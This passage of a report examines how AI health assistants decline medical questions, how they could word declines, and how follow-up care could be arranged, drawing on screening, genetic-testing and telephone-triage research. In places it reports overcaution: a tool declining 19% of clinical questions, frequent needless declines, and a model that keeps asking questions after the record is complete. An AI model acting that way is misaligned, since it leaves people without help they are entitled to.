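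This reply is convincing for recording and next steps, but declines are harder to identify than laboratory results, which come with a category. A decline can look like an answer, so a company could avoid the duty by making its assistant give general facts instead of openly declining. The rule would need to define a decline by whether the person got the judgment they asked for, and someone would have to check a sample of ordinary replies as well as the recorded declines. Automated sorting would help with a rough count, but the judging model in Kirichenko and colleagues' study made too many errors to settle whether a company broke the law in a particular case.

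Such a rule would also do nothing to prevent the more common mistake of answering too soon, and might make it more frequent if only declines create paperwork. A regulator would therefore have to audit answers as well as declines, just as CLIA requires a second look at some negative smears.

It is harder to require companies to follow up on declined cases than to record them. Utah can ask what happened to a prescription renewal because Doctronic has verified the patient's identity. Doctronic doesn't know who most users of its free assistant are, and some people ask the assistant about their health because it is anonymous. A company can count the cases its assistant declines without knowing users' names, but to check whether someone found care, it would have to ask them to give up some privacy.

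## How should an assistant tell a person that it is declining?

A company that records every decline still has to decide what to tell the person. Laboratories and clinics have had to explain unclear results for decades, and studies of their patients show that people readily interpret an unclear result as a clear one.

### How patients read an unclear result

An uninformative result should not change a patient's decisions. Sah, Elias and Ariely (2013), in *Investigation momentum*, tested whether it does by asking 727 men aged 40 to 75 to imagine one of four situations and say whether they would have a prostate biopsy. The figures come from I.M. Matters' *Emphasize potential prostate biopsy and cancer treatment outcomes* (2013).

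| Imagined PSA result | Would have a biopsy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 13% |
| No test | 25% |
| Inconclusive | 40% |
| Elevated | 62% |

According to Health Imaging's *What can radiology do to curb investigation momentum?*, the inconclusive result gave no information about the likelihood of cancer. Yet it moved the men's responses about 40% of the way from those of the "no test" group to those of the "elevated" group. The men were only imagining a result, and the no-test group read nothing about PSA, so reading about it may explain part of the difference.

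Real patients with an uncertain genetic variant show something similar. *The counselees' view of an Unclassified Variant in BRCA1/2* (Vos, Otten and colleagues, 2008) reports interviews with 24 Dutch women, held about three years after they had received such a result in a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer. Sixteen correctly recalled that the result was uninformative. But when asked what it meant to them, 19 of the 24 interpreted it as a genetic predisposition to cancer. Ten of those 19 had had preventive surgery, compared with none of the other five.

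Some of these women may have been right, since most already had cancer and four later learned that their variant was harmful. A woman who has had surgery may also later see her result as more alarming than she did at the time. The counsellors' letters probably didn't help. Twenty of the 24 letters described the variant as uninformative, but 21 set out the options for managing risk as if it were harmful, and 13 called it a "mutation". Vos and colleagues found no link between the letters and the women's interpretations, though with 24 women they could have detected only a very strong one. A patient could reasonably pay more attention to the recommended action than to the caveat.

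Other patients make the opposite mistake and take an uncertain result for good news. Rao and colleagues, cited by Vos and colleagues, found that 59% of people with an uncertain variant reported it as a negative result. *Left in limbo* studied people with bowel cancer who had an unclear result for Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk. Five of them thought the result ruled out any inherited risk. The review *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients* reports that people who take an uncertain variant for good news can feel elated or relieved.

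The evidence on what patients do after an uncertain result is mixed. Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, studied 326 women in Florida with cancer in one breast who could have had only the lump removed. Of the 91 with an uncertain variant, 23 (25%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 (15%) of the 235 with a negative result. Only 8 of those 23 had the variant in a gene linked to breast cancer, which suggests some women misunderstood the result. But two earlier studies found no such difference, and this one covers a single hospital.

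An assistant that declines to answer can therefore falsely reassure people or falsely alarm them. If it only warns them not to feel reassured, it may push those who already fear the worst towards tests they don't need.

### What gets lost in a conversation

The best evidence on how people use an AI assistant for health questions comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical problems drawn from a set of ten, such as a sudden severe headache in a 20-year-old student. Participants named the conditions that might explain the problem and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches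 or their own knowledge.

The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full description directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Information went missing at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with real users, largely because users had left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Users also often left the right condition out of their final answer after a model had mentioned it, and this second loss was larger. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions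 per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got the advice to lie down in a dark room.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But the failures came mostly from the interaction between the model and the user, and Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted them. More recent work by Handler and colleagues also suggests that newer models still answer too soon when details are missing.

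Bean and colleagues' results suggest how declines could fail, although they didn't study declines. A reply that asks for more information should name the missing fact, because the person may not know which facts matter. A decline that lists five possible causes and three places to get help leaves the person to choose among them, which the study's users did badly. People would probably be more likely to remember and act on one clear next step.

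### Words, numbers and highlighting

Researchers have tested several ways for an AI to express doubt, and only some of them help, according to the summary of earlier work in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In two experiments, each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of AI replies, four of which were wrong.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) had 404 participants. In two of the groups, half of the replies began with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people the model's uncertainty as a single score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on individual words.

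| Experiment | How the AI showed doubt | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I’m Not Sure, But…* | Not at all | 81% | 64% |
| | First person | 75% | 73% |
| | Impersonal | 78% | 68% |
| | No AI available | 58% | 74% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Not at all | 67% | 66% |
| | One score | 66% | 62% |
| | Score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| | Highlighted words | 73% | 65% |

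Only first-person doubt significantly improved accuracy, but the difference in accuracy between people who saw "I'm not sure" and people who saw "there is uncertainty" could be due to chance, so the first wording isn't clearly better. The numbers did not improve accuracy. The single score made people less confident in their own answers, and the highlighting made them agree with the AI more often. People who saw a score for each step also checked less, clicking on links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% among people who were shown no uncertainty. Perhaps the detail made it look as if someone had already checked the answer.

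The gain from first-person doubt seems to have come from making participants more careful in general. The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so the doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants in that group were about as accurate on confident replies (74%) as on doubtful ones (76%). More caution was bound to help when half the replies were wrong. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the same caution could make people reject good answers.

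Of the groups in both experiments, the one without any AI most resembles people whose question an assistant has declined. Nearly all of them searched the internet, and 74% of their answers were correct, ten percentage points more than in the group that received confident replies. When a system is wrong half the time, declining may serve people better than guessing. But these were factual questions with answers online, and the man with the brown patch on his shin can't look up whether his patch is dangerous.

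In both experiments, the doubt accompanied an answer, so participants always had something to agree or disagree with. A decline contains no answer, so its wording may affect people differently.

### Why a standing disclaimer isn't a decline

Chatbots have largely stopped saying that they aren't doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put each of 500 medical questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't replace one. The share of replies with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022 to 0.97% for the models from 2025.

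They report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure looks like a mistake. One of the four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, still added a disclaimer to between 26% and 69% of its replies, depending on the type of image. The four models' rates average about 10%, which is still a fall from 2023 but a much smaller one.

The models had mostly stopped saying "I'm not a doctor", but they still told people to see one. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026), four models accessed in July 2025 answered 227 real patients' questions, and 97% of the 908 replies indicated that the person should consult a professional. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding, because they didn't count phrases such as "consult your physician", which don't describe the model's limits.

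Because 97% of replies included the advice, it was nearly useless as a signal of urgency. About a third of the questions were of low urgency, and they received 308 replies. Only 27 replies in the whole study lacked the advice, so even if all 27 answered low-urgency questions, 91% of the low-urgency replies included it. The advice was therefore at most 1.1 times as common for urgent questions as for low-urgency ones. A diagnostic test with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 would be almost uninformative. The strength of the advice was more informative, since all four models recommended urgent care more often when the question was more urgent.

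A standing disclaimer comes with an answer, so the person still receives the judgment they asked for and can act on it. The disclaimer stays the same whether the model is nearly certain or guessing, so it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. A decline instead withholds one particular judgment, for a reason that applies to that question. If the man's assistant adds "please see a health professional" to every reply about health, he has no way to notice that this time the sentence replaced the answer.

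Making the disclaimer more prominent may not help much either. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short paragraphs of advice on medicine, finance and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, in bold or not at all. Its position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Some took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the bold version.

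### What a radiologist writes when a mammogram is incomplete

Breast imaging has a better model. When a mammogram needs more images, the facility has to send the patient a letter in plain language, and ACR publishes one that facilities can adapt, the *Sample Lay Letter for Need Additional Imaging Evaluation*. Its main parts come in this order:

| Part of the letter | What it gives the patient | What it leaves out |
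|---|---|---|
| The images "showed a finding that requires additional imaging studies" | The examination isn't finished, and why | What the finding was |
| "Most such findings are benign (not cancer)." | The likely outcome, without a promise | How many |
| "Please call [telephone #] to schedule an appointment" | What to do and whom to call | A deadline |
| Mammograms miss some cancers, so mention any lump to your provider | A reason not to rely on the images alone | How soon to do it |
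| Breast density | Information that federal rules require | Any link to the unfinished examination |
| Where the report went and where the images are on file | Who else has the result | Whether that person will call |
| The radiologist's name | Who interpreted the images | |

The first three sentences give the most important information in a sensible order. A patient who reads no further knows that the examination is incomplete, that cancer is possible but unlikely, and which number to call. The paragraph on density is longer than those three sentences combined and is unrelated to the missing images, so a facility would do better to keep it separate from the instructions.

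The most serious gap in the sample letter is that it gives patients no deadline for calling. ACR tells facilities that a letter about an abnormal result must give clear direction on the next steps, and suggests telling patients when to expect the letter. The template also lets the facility choose between "additional or prior" images, but includes the same request to book an appointment for "these tests" in either case. A woman whose radiologist only needs her old mammograms has no test to book and needs to know who will request the images.

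An AI assistant should be careful about copying the second sentence. Radiologists can write that most such findings are harmless because they have seen an image and know how such cases usually turn out. An assistant that couldn't make out the man's photograph hasn't seen what kind of patch he has. Telling him "Most patches like this are harmless" would imply that it had, and he might reasonably not pursue the matter further.

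### Rewriting a poor decline

Suppose that the man sends his photograph and gets this reply:

> I'm not able to provide a medical diagnosis. Please consult a healthcare professional if you have any concerns.

It is polite and true, but it leaves out nearly everything he needs. "If you have any concerns" even returns the question to him, since he asked because he didn't know whether to be concerned. A better version, for the case where the photograph is the problem, might be:

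> I haven't judged whether the patch on your shin is dangerous, because the photo is too dark for me to see its edges and colours. That isn't a sign that it's harmless or that it's cancer. If it is new, growing, changing colour or bleeding, call your family doctor today and ask for an appointment this week. If not, show it to your doctor within a month. A daylight photo may let me tell you more, but please don't wait for my answer before you call.

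The time limits are only an illustration, and a clinician would have to set the real ones. Each change has a reason:

- **What the assistant did not assess.** "A medical diagnosis" could mean anything. The new version names the one judgment that is missing, so the man can't mistake general facts about skin for an answer about his patch.
- **Why.** The man needs the reason to know whether another photograph could help. If a rule were the cause, the sentence should give that reason, and the offer to look at another photograph should go. If both applied, the message should mention both.
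- **Neither good news nor bad news.** Patients misread unclear results both ways, so the sentence has to block both. It also has to be true. If the man had written that the patch was bleeding, the assistant would have a reason for concern, and "it isn't a sign of cancer" would be wrong.
- **How soon.** The first version leaves the timing to him. The new one gives two time limits and the signs that separate them, much as a woman with a slightly abnormal smear gets either a colposcopy or a date to return.
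- **Where.** "A healthcare professional" could be a pharmacist, a surgeon or an ambulance crew. A named kind of doctor is easier to act on, but the assistant needs to know where the person lives. In one of Bean and colleagues' conversations, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a person in Britain.
- **What would resolve it.** The daylight photograph comes last because it is the easiest step, and the man might otherwise take more pictures instead of calling.

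Hardly any of this has been tested on people who use AI assistants:

| Part of the decline | Evidence from AI users | Otherwise inferred from |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant did not assess | None | The mammogram letter |
| Why | Partial: first-person doubt made people more careful, but it came with an answer | Laboratory reports that give a reason |
| Neither good nor bad news | None | Patients with uncertain variants, and men imagining a PSA result |
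| How soon | None | Follow-up rules for cervical smears |
| Where | None for a single named service | The phone number in the mammogram letter |
| What would resolve it | Indirect: users leave out important facts, but nobody tested naming them | Retesting after a failed control |

The weakest part may be the sentence about good and bad news. Most of the women Vos and colleagues interviewed remembered that their result was uninformative, but many of them still believed it meant they had a predisposition. So the man could remember the sentence perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Perceiving cancer-risks and heredity-likelihood in genetic-counseling* (2011) recommends that counsellors discuss both what patients recall and how they interpret it. An assistant could do this more easily than a letter could, by asking the man what he plans to do about the patch. If he said he was relieved,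 it could correct him at once.

Researchers could test these parts without much difficulty by repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with assistants that decline, giving each group a different version of the message, and comparing the actions people choose. Some of the cases should be harmless, because otherwise a message that sends everyone to a doctor would look perfect.

### Would a fuller decline frighten people?

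*Couples experiences of receiving uncertain results following prenatal microarray or exome sequencing*, a review of studies on genetic tests in pregnancy, found that uncertain variants often caused extra stress. One participant hadn't known that an inconclusive result was possible. Some clinicians had limited what they told participants for fear of upsetting them, but those participants then complained of having too little information.

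Other patients take such results more calmly. Clinicians in *Clinical providers' experiences with returning results from genomic sequencing* reported that many people reacted positively or neutrally to an uncertain variant, particularly families whose earlier tests had not produced a diagnosis. Macefield, Metcalfe and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of prostate cancer testing*, followed 330 men who had a raised PSA level and then a biopsy that found no cancer. The testing and the result did not greatly affect most of them. However, these men eventually got an answer, and someone whose question is declined may not.

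Needless action is a more serious worry than anxiety. If a decline works like the inconclusive PSA result, 15 more people in every 100 might want an invasive test that they would otherwise have avoided. This is a reason for the assistant to tell people which signs separate an urgent case from one that can wait. A bare "see a doctor" doesn't tell someone with a harmless patch that they can take their time. Bean and colleagues did not find that people who used the models rated their problem as significantly more urgent than the control group did. This is mildly reassuring, but probably few of those conversations ended in a decline.

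Warning people in advance may also soften the effect. In *Views of Israeli healthcare professionals regarding communication of genetic variants*, most clinicians said that they warn patients before a genetic test that the result may be "in-between". One counsellor found that this made the conversation afterwards much easier. An assistant could also tell people, before they upload a photograph, that it may not be able to judge it. Some of the same clinicians told patients that an uncertain variant was a good, normal result. This is kind, but it risks the false reassurance that declining is supposed to prevent.

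### Would people learn to ignore it?

The other objection is that people would learn to ignore frequent declines, as they probably have with disclaimers. A company that finds declining easy and legally safe may have its assistant do it too often, and a longer message might then only add text that people skip.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people's willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when half of the replies expressed first-person doubt. One participant found the answers "very non-committal" and the system hard to trust as a result. Someone who gives up on a cautious assistant may turn to one that always answers, and be worse off. Expressing doubt impersonally didn't reduce willingness to use the system, so a company might be tempted to prefer it, but it also did less to improve accuracy.

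The objection is a strong argument against declining often, but only a weak one against explaining a decline properly. People learn to ignore a message that is always the same, and the new version varies because it names the particular patch, photograph and week. Declines would also be easier to notice, even with the same wording, if the assistant stopped recommending a doctor in replies to minor questions where the person doesn't need one.

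## What should happen after an assistant declines?

Even a well-worded decline leaves the person to find care alone. Laboratories and screening programmes face the same problem after an unclear result, and researchers have measured how many patients don't get follow-up care and what reduces that number.

### How often follow-up fails

Estimates of failed follow-up vary widely. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites a review in which the rate ranged from 6.8% of abnormal result alerts in one study to 62% of abnormal glucose tests in another. Part of the difference comes from what each study counted as follow-up.

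Figures for indeterminate results are scarcer. Martinez-Gutierrez, Chima and colleagues (2023), in *Failure to follow up abnormal test results associated with cervical cancer*, report that 12.8% of women with an ASC-US smear in a Canadian study had no recorded repeat smear or colposcopy. For mammograms, Reece, Neal and colleagues (2021), in *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, cite a small study in which 25.5% of women with an "Incomplete" result had no follow-up within three months. The figure was 33% for women with either of the two most worrying results.

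*A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up* (Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest trial of remedies here. Its 11,980 patients, at 44 US practices, were overdue for follow-up of an abnormal cancer screening test. Under usual care, 22.9% completed follow-up within 120 days. A reminder in the electronic health record made no difference (22.7%). Adding a letter and a phone call to the patient raised the figure to 31.0%, and also adding a navigator, who helped with obstacles such as transport, raised it only to 31.4%. Contacting patients directly worked better than relying on a reminder that they or their doctor might see at the next visit. Even with a navigator, more than two-thirds did not complete follow-up within 120 days, although these patients had all missed a due date before the trial.

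Most of the remedies in the next table had larger effects. Its mammogram figures come from Reece and colleagues' review and the cervical ones from Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues':

| Remedy | Design | Missed follow-up without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists remind doctors about overdue mammograms | Cohort study | 71.6% | 32.5% |
| A nurse counsels women after an abnormal mammogram and helps arrange care | Randomised trial | 43% | 23% |
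| Phone reminder before a colposcopy | Randomised trial, high risk of bias | 24% | 10% |
| Colposcopy at the clinic that took the smear | Before-and-after study | 13% | 4% |
| Women receive smear results directly | Randomised trial | 47.2% | 42.9% |

*Interventions to increase follow-up of abnormal cervical cancer screening results* (Lopez Varon, Geng and colleagues, 2024) pooled studies of such programmes. On average, the programmes multiplied the odds of follow-up by 1.81, and those that combined several approaches multiplied them by 3.01. If 60% of women would have had follow-up anyway, the share would rise to 73% with an average programme and 82% with a combined one. The second estimate is less certain because few programmes combined approaches.

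The smallest share of patients was lost to follow-up where the organisation that took the images also tracked the patients. Reece and colleagues describe a US radiology department that wrote to patients and arranged their tests itself, asking the referring doctor for help only if it couldn't reach someone. It lost 1% of patients. In Denmark, the law gives a woman her screening result within 10 working days and an appointment for further imaging within another 6. Jørgensen, Sagstad and colleagues (2024), in *Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening*, found that 248 of 24,645 recalled Danish women, again 1%, had no follow-up within six months. Norway had the same rate, so Denmark's legal deadlines can't be the whole explanation. Both countries run national programmes and can trace every woman through registers.

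Hospitals have also tried booking the next appointment before a patient leaves the emergency department. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* found that a confirmed appointment seemed to improve attendance the most. Patients given instructions for making their own appointment often didn't appear to read them. But when Sutton, Gu and Diercks (2021), in *Impact of Social Determinants of Health, Health Literacy, Self-perceived Risk*, followed 146 people with chest pain who left with an appointment, only 36.3% kept it. Those who thought their risk of heart disease was low were the least likely to go.

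### What telephone nurses do

Nurses who advise callers by phone have the job most like an assistant's. They can't examine callers, and they often have to send them elsewhere.

In England, people with an urgent but not life-threatening problem can call NHS 111. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) describe its two steps in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*. Call handlers without medical training work through questions on a screen, then send about 24% of callers to emergency care and 8% to services such as a family doctor or pharmacy, and advise 15% to look after themselves. They refer about half to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, calls them back and assesses them again. Callers don't have to find the clinician or arrange the second call.

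Sexton and colleagues examined 98,946 calls that went through both steps. The call handlers rated 71% of them as needing care within two hours, and 21% of those callers went to an emergency department within a day. The clinicians rated only 20% as that urgent, and 46% of those callers went. The clinicians look much more accurate, but people are also more likely to go to an emergency department if a nurse has just told them to.

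The clinicians also missed some serious cases. Emergency staff later judged that 3,003 of the callers needed immediate or very urgent care, but the clinicians had judged that 16.4% of these could wait more than six hours. Sexton and colleagues classify only 1.7% of all calls as possibly underrated, but that figure is low mainly because most callers weren't seriously ill. The odds of underrating a patient who then needed a hospital bed varied about 16-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians.

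Results from other services vary just as much. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, assessors found that nurses had seriously or moderately underrated 3.7% of calls and general practitioners 7.3%, but nurses sent people to more care than they needed about twice as often as general practitioners did. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a Dutch study using undercover callers, found that staff underestimated the urgency in 41% of calls. The right advice in these scripted cases depended on asking a particular question, which made them harder than the average call. Even so, staff scored only 21% of the agreed standard for asking the obligatory questions.

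Handing a patient over to a nurse therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but there is much less evidence on automated triage. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for prospective studies of AI triage with real patients and found four. All four tools followed fixed rules, unlike modern chatbots, and none of the studies measured harm directly.

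### Whether people follow the advice

Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, linked NHS 111 calls in London to records of urgent and emergency care. The records showed the advice for only about a third of cases.

| Advice | Followed it | No later contact on record |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance is coming | 69% | 10% |
| Go to an emergency department | 42% | 34% |
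| See a family doctor or local service | 35% | 54% |
| Look after yourself | 83% | 83% |

The 35% is probably too low, because the records included out-of-hours doctors but not ordinary daytime appointments. In *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, 47.6% of callers whom NHS 111 had referred to primary care contacted a primary care service first.

The emergency figures are more reliable. Besides the 42% who went to an emergency department, about 23% used another urgent service, so 65% reached some kind of care. When an ambulance was on its way, 82% either went with it or travelled to the emergency department themselves. These callers were probably sicker and so more willing to go, but they also had less to arrange.

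People also disregard advice by seeking more urgent care than it recommends. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021) found in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* that 11% of callers in Yorkshire and the Humber went to an emergency department after NHS 111 had advised self-care or primary care, though some of them may have been right to go.

### A pathway for each cause of decline

An assistant should first check for danger signs, because they matter more than its reason for declining. If someone sends a blurred photograph of a rash and mentions a fever and a stiff neck, the assistant should tell them to go to emergency care without asking for a sharper picture. The table sets out a possible pathway, with illustrative time limits.

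| Situation | Next step | Owner | Deadline | Record | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signs | Emergency care, with an offer to connect the call | Developer, until the emergency service answers | At once | Signs, advice and time | The emergency service takes over |
| Missing fact | Ask for it | Developer | Same conversation | Question and reply | An answer, or a hand-over if the person doesn't know |
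| Unreadable input | Ask for another and say what to change | Developer | Two more tries | What was wrong each time | An answer, or a hand-over |
| Conflicting evidence, or a question beyond the system's competence | Hand over to a clinician with a summary | Developer, until a clinician accepts; then the clinician | Acceptance within an hour if the person may need care that day, otherwise by the next working day | Summary, recipient and time of acceptance | The clinician gives the person a decision |
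| Policy refusal | Name a service that can help | Developer | Same conversation | The rule and the service | The person reaches the service or no longer wants it |

When a fact is missing, the assistant should ask for it only if the reply could change its answer. It also needs a limit on how many questions it asks, since Yang and Wu's experiment showed that a model may keep asking even when the record is complete.

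The limit on new photographs is based on the eye-screening trial, where changing the conditions helped more than simply repeating the attempt. The assistant should therefore suggest a specific change, such as "take it by a window", rather than say "try again". After three poor photographs, a clinician probably needs to see the skin in person.

A useful hand-over summary is short and includes the question in the person's own words, the facts they reported, the judgment the assistant couldn't make and why, and any advice they have already received. If two guidelines conflict, it should include both recommendations word for word. If the question is beyond the system's competence, the summary should specify the skill the case needs, so that a heart tracing doesn't go to a nurse who can't read one. The clinician should also be able to open the original conversation, because the assistant may have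 left an important detail out of the summary.

Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Semi-Urgent Results Policy* shows what acceptance can involve. It covers results, including ambiguous ones, that pose no immediate threat but could soon have severe consequences if nobody acts. Laboratory staff phone a clinician responsible for the patient and ask the clinician to read back the patient's identifiers. They record who called, whom they reached, the time and the result. An assistant that only emailed a summary to a clinic's general inbox wouldn't meet this standard. The laboratory holds results that arrive after 5 p.m. until 8 a.m., which suits clinics that close at night, but a person who asks an assistant at midnight may need a service that is open then.

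Policy refusals need more care than their row in the table indicates. If a rule bars the assistant from advising on doses, a pharmacist can usually help. But if the person has already taken too many tablets, this is an emergency, and the assistant should direct them to emergency care or a poison centre regardless of the rule.

Some people won't reply or won't go, so a case also needs a way to close without success. The navigators in *Implementing a successful patient navigation program for follow-up colonoscopy* called each patient up to 18 times and then sent a closing letter, all within 30 days. *A Plan-Do-Study-Act Approach to the Development, Implementation and Evaluation* describes a breast screening programme in which the navigator contacts the referring clinic or a community partner after six failed attempts to reach a patient. An assistant could reasonably send far fewer messages,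 but in an urgent case it would have to send them within hours. If a case closes without success, the assistant should record it as "not reached" so that nobody later counts it as resolved.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 health conversations and declines in 500 of them. Of those 500 people, 20 need care within a day. If the assistant only advises people to see someone and 60% of the 20 do, 12 get care and 8 don't. If it instead books a hand-over for everyone and 90% of the 20 complete it, 18 get care and 2 don't.

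That takes 500 bookings to get care to 6 more people, or about 83 bookings for each of them. Roughly sorting the cases first would reduce the work. Suppose the assistant flags 100 of the 500 cases as possibly urgent, and these include 18 of the 20. It books hand-overs for those 100 and gives only advice to the other 400.

| Approach | Bookings | People without the care they need | Bookings per extra person who gets care |
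|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0 | 8 | |
| Hand-over for all 500 | 500 | 2 | 83 |
| Hand-over for the 100 flagged | 100 | 2.6 | 19 |

Sorting does almost as well with a fifth of the bookings, but only if the assistant can recognise 18 of the 20. That assumption is optimistic, because the assistant has just failed to answer the question.

The 60% is plausible. Among London callers advised to go to an emergency department, 65% reached some kind of care, and a 2012 meta-analysis that Nakubulwa and colleagues cite has a similar figure of 62%. But in one study that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, 53% of the people whom a tool directed to emergency care made no emergency visit within 48 hours. At that rate, about 11 of the 20 would go without care.

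The 90% figure is less certain. In *Association between continuity of care and attendance of post-discharge follow-up*, patients attended 87% of appointments after a psychiatric emergency, and people in England miss 8.6% of planned appointments with a general practitioner. But at the 36% rate that Sutton and colleagues found for chest pain, about 13 of the 20 would go without care, more than with bare advice at 60%. The two rates come from different groups of patients, so booking an appointment probably doesn't make people less likely to go. A developer would still need to measure its own completion rate before claiming that its hand-overs work.

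### Nobody is waiting for the result

The biggest difference between a laboratory and an assistant is that a clinician usually orders a laboratory test. That clinician expects a result and knows how to reach the patient. When the man with the brown patch on his shin uploads his photograph, nobody else knows that he asked. If the assistant declines and he does nothing, no doctor will know to follow up.

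People who hang up before NHS 111 answers are in a similar position to users whom an assistant declines to answer. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) reports that this happens in nearly 18% of 20.6 million calls a year, or about 3.7 million. Nobody has assessed these callers, so nobody can say which of them need care. An assistant at least has the conversation, in which the person may have mentioned chest pain.

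The clinician who ordered a test is also a weaker safeguard than they seem. *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* surveyed primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system. Almost a third had seen at least one patient in the previous two weeks whose treatment was delayed by a missed result. In *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening*, only 14.5% of practitioners said their practice would alert them automatically if a patient was overdue for follow-up of an abnormal cervical test. The radiology department that lost only 1% of its patients handled most of the follow-up itself.

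This suggests that the developer should be responsible for the case until someone else accepts it, because only the developer and the person who asked can know that the assistant declined. Some people may not want to be pursued over a private question they asked a computer, which is a good reason to make follow-up optional and to offer it only when a delay could do harm. For example, someone who asks out of curiosity how a pacemaker works doesn't need a follow-up call.

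### People without a doctor

Telling people to "show it to your doctor" doesn't help those who don't have one. *Randomized controlled trial to improve primary care follow-up among emergency department patients* lists not having a doctor among the barriers to follow-up, along with a lack of appointments, insurance problems and unclear instructions.

NEJM Clinician describes a system at a San Diego hospital that let emergency physicians book appointments at three community clinics for patients who lived in a low-income area and had no primary care. Patients left with the date, time and place of the appointment, a map, and directions for public transport. An assistant could do the same only if clinics had agreed in advance to reserve appointments for it. Where there is a public nurse line, the assistant could connect the person to that instead, since callers don't need to have a doctor.

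### Privacy

A hand-over requires personal details that many users have chosen not to give. The assistant can ask for them at that point, tell users who will see them, and delete them when the case closes.

The assistant could offer a reference code to people who want to stay anonymous to the developer. The person calls the nurse line and reads out the code, and the nurse uses it to open the summary. The developer can see from the code's use that the hand-over took place, but not who the person is. This wouldn't help someone who never calls, because they could only be reminded through the assistant.

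### Clinic capacity and cost

Suppose an assistant has a million health conversations a day and declines in 5% of them. Handing over every decline would produce 50,000 cases a day, about as many calls as NHS 111 handles for the whole of England. Handing over one in five would produce 10,000. If each took a nurse ten minutes, the work would fill more than 200 eight-hour shifts a day.

Existing services couldn't easily take on the people an assistant sends to them. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* found that callers who were supposed to reach primary care within two hours often didn't, even when they made contact. A developer that sends people to clinics without adding capacity may only make everyone wait longer.

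It would be fairer for the developer to pay for the nurses who take over when its assistant declines, although the cost might tempt the developer to have the assistant guess instead. Reminders are much cheaper than nurses. In Healio's *Intervention improves follow-up of abnormal cancer screening results in primary care* (2023), an expert commenting on Atlas and colleagues' trial described the costs of outreach as "likely modest". But the practices in the trial already had each patient's address and phone number.

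### What developers should publish

A decline rate on its own says little. KevinMD reports that UpToDate Expert AI, a specialised clinical tool, declined 19% of real clinical questions in one study, far more than general-purpose models did. The figure could reflect good judgment or needless caution, depending on why the tool declined and whether it directed people somewhere safe. Four measures together would be much more informative:

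| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decline rate by cause | Declines for each cause, divided by all health questions | A low rate may mean that the assistant answers when it shouldn't |
| Completed hand-overs | Cases in which a clinician gave a decision, divided by all cases that needed a hand-over | The rate rises if the developer leaves out people who never replied |
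| Time to care | Share of people who reached care by the deadline, along with the median time | A median hides the few who waited longest |
| Harm among those declined | Serious harm in a sample that clinicians follow up | People who came to harm may be the least likely to reply |

Developers should also break these figures down by language, age and other characteristics. None of the four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues found compared triage accuracy between such groups, although three had collected some of the data.

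Harm is the hardest of the four to measure. Where people consent and health records are linked, a developer could follow Sexton and colleagues and count emergency visits and hospital admissions within 24 hours of a decline. It should also count them after similar questions the assistant answered, because otherwise nobody can tell whether declining was safer.

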